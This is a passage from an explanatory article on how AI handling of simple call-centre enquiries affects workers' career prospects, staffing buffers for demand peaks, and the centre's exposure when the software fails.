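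Career prospects suffer too, because call centres have been a common way into office work in poorer countries. Workers who lose simple enquiries to AI seldom get the better jobs it creates. By Revelio's count, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

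A smaller team also needs proportionally more spare staff to handle peaks. Call-centre planners often add spare staff in proportion to the square root of the workload. A centre with enough work to keep 100 people busy might employ 110, or 10% extra, while one with work for 25 might need 30, or 20% extra. A firm that cuts its staff in line with the workload will therefore have longer queues.

Finally, the easy contacts can all return to staff at once. If the software fails for a morning, or a vendor's update makes it give wrong refunds, the centre in the example has 900 minutes of work, as it normally did before adopting the software, but only enough staff for 675.
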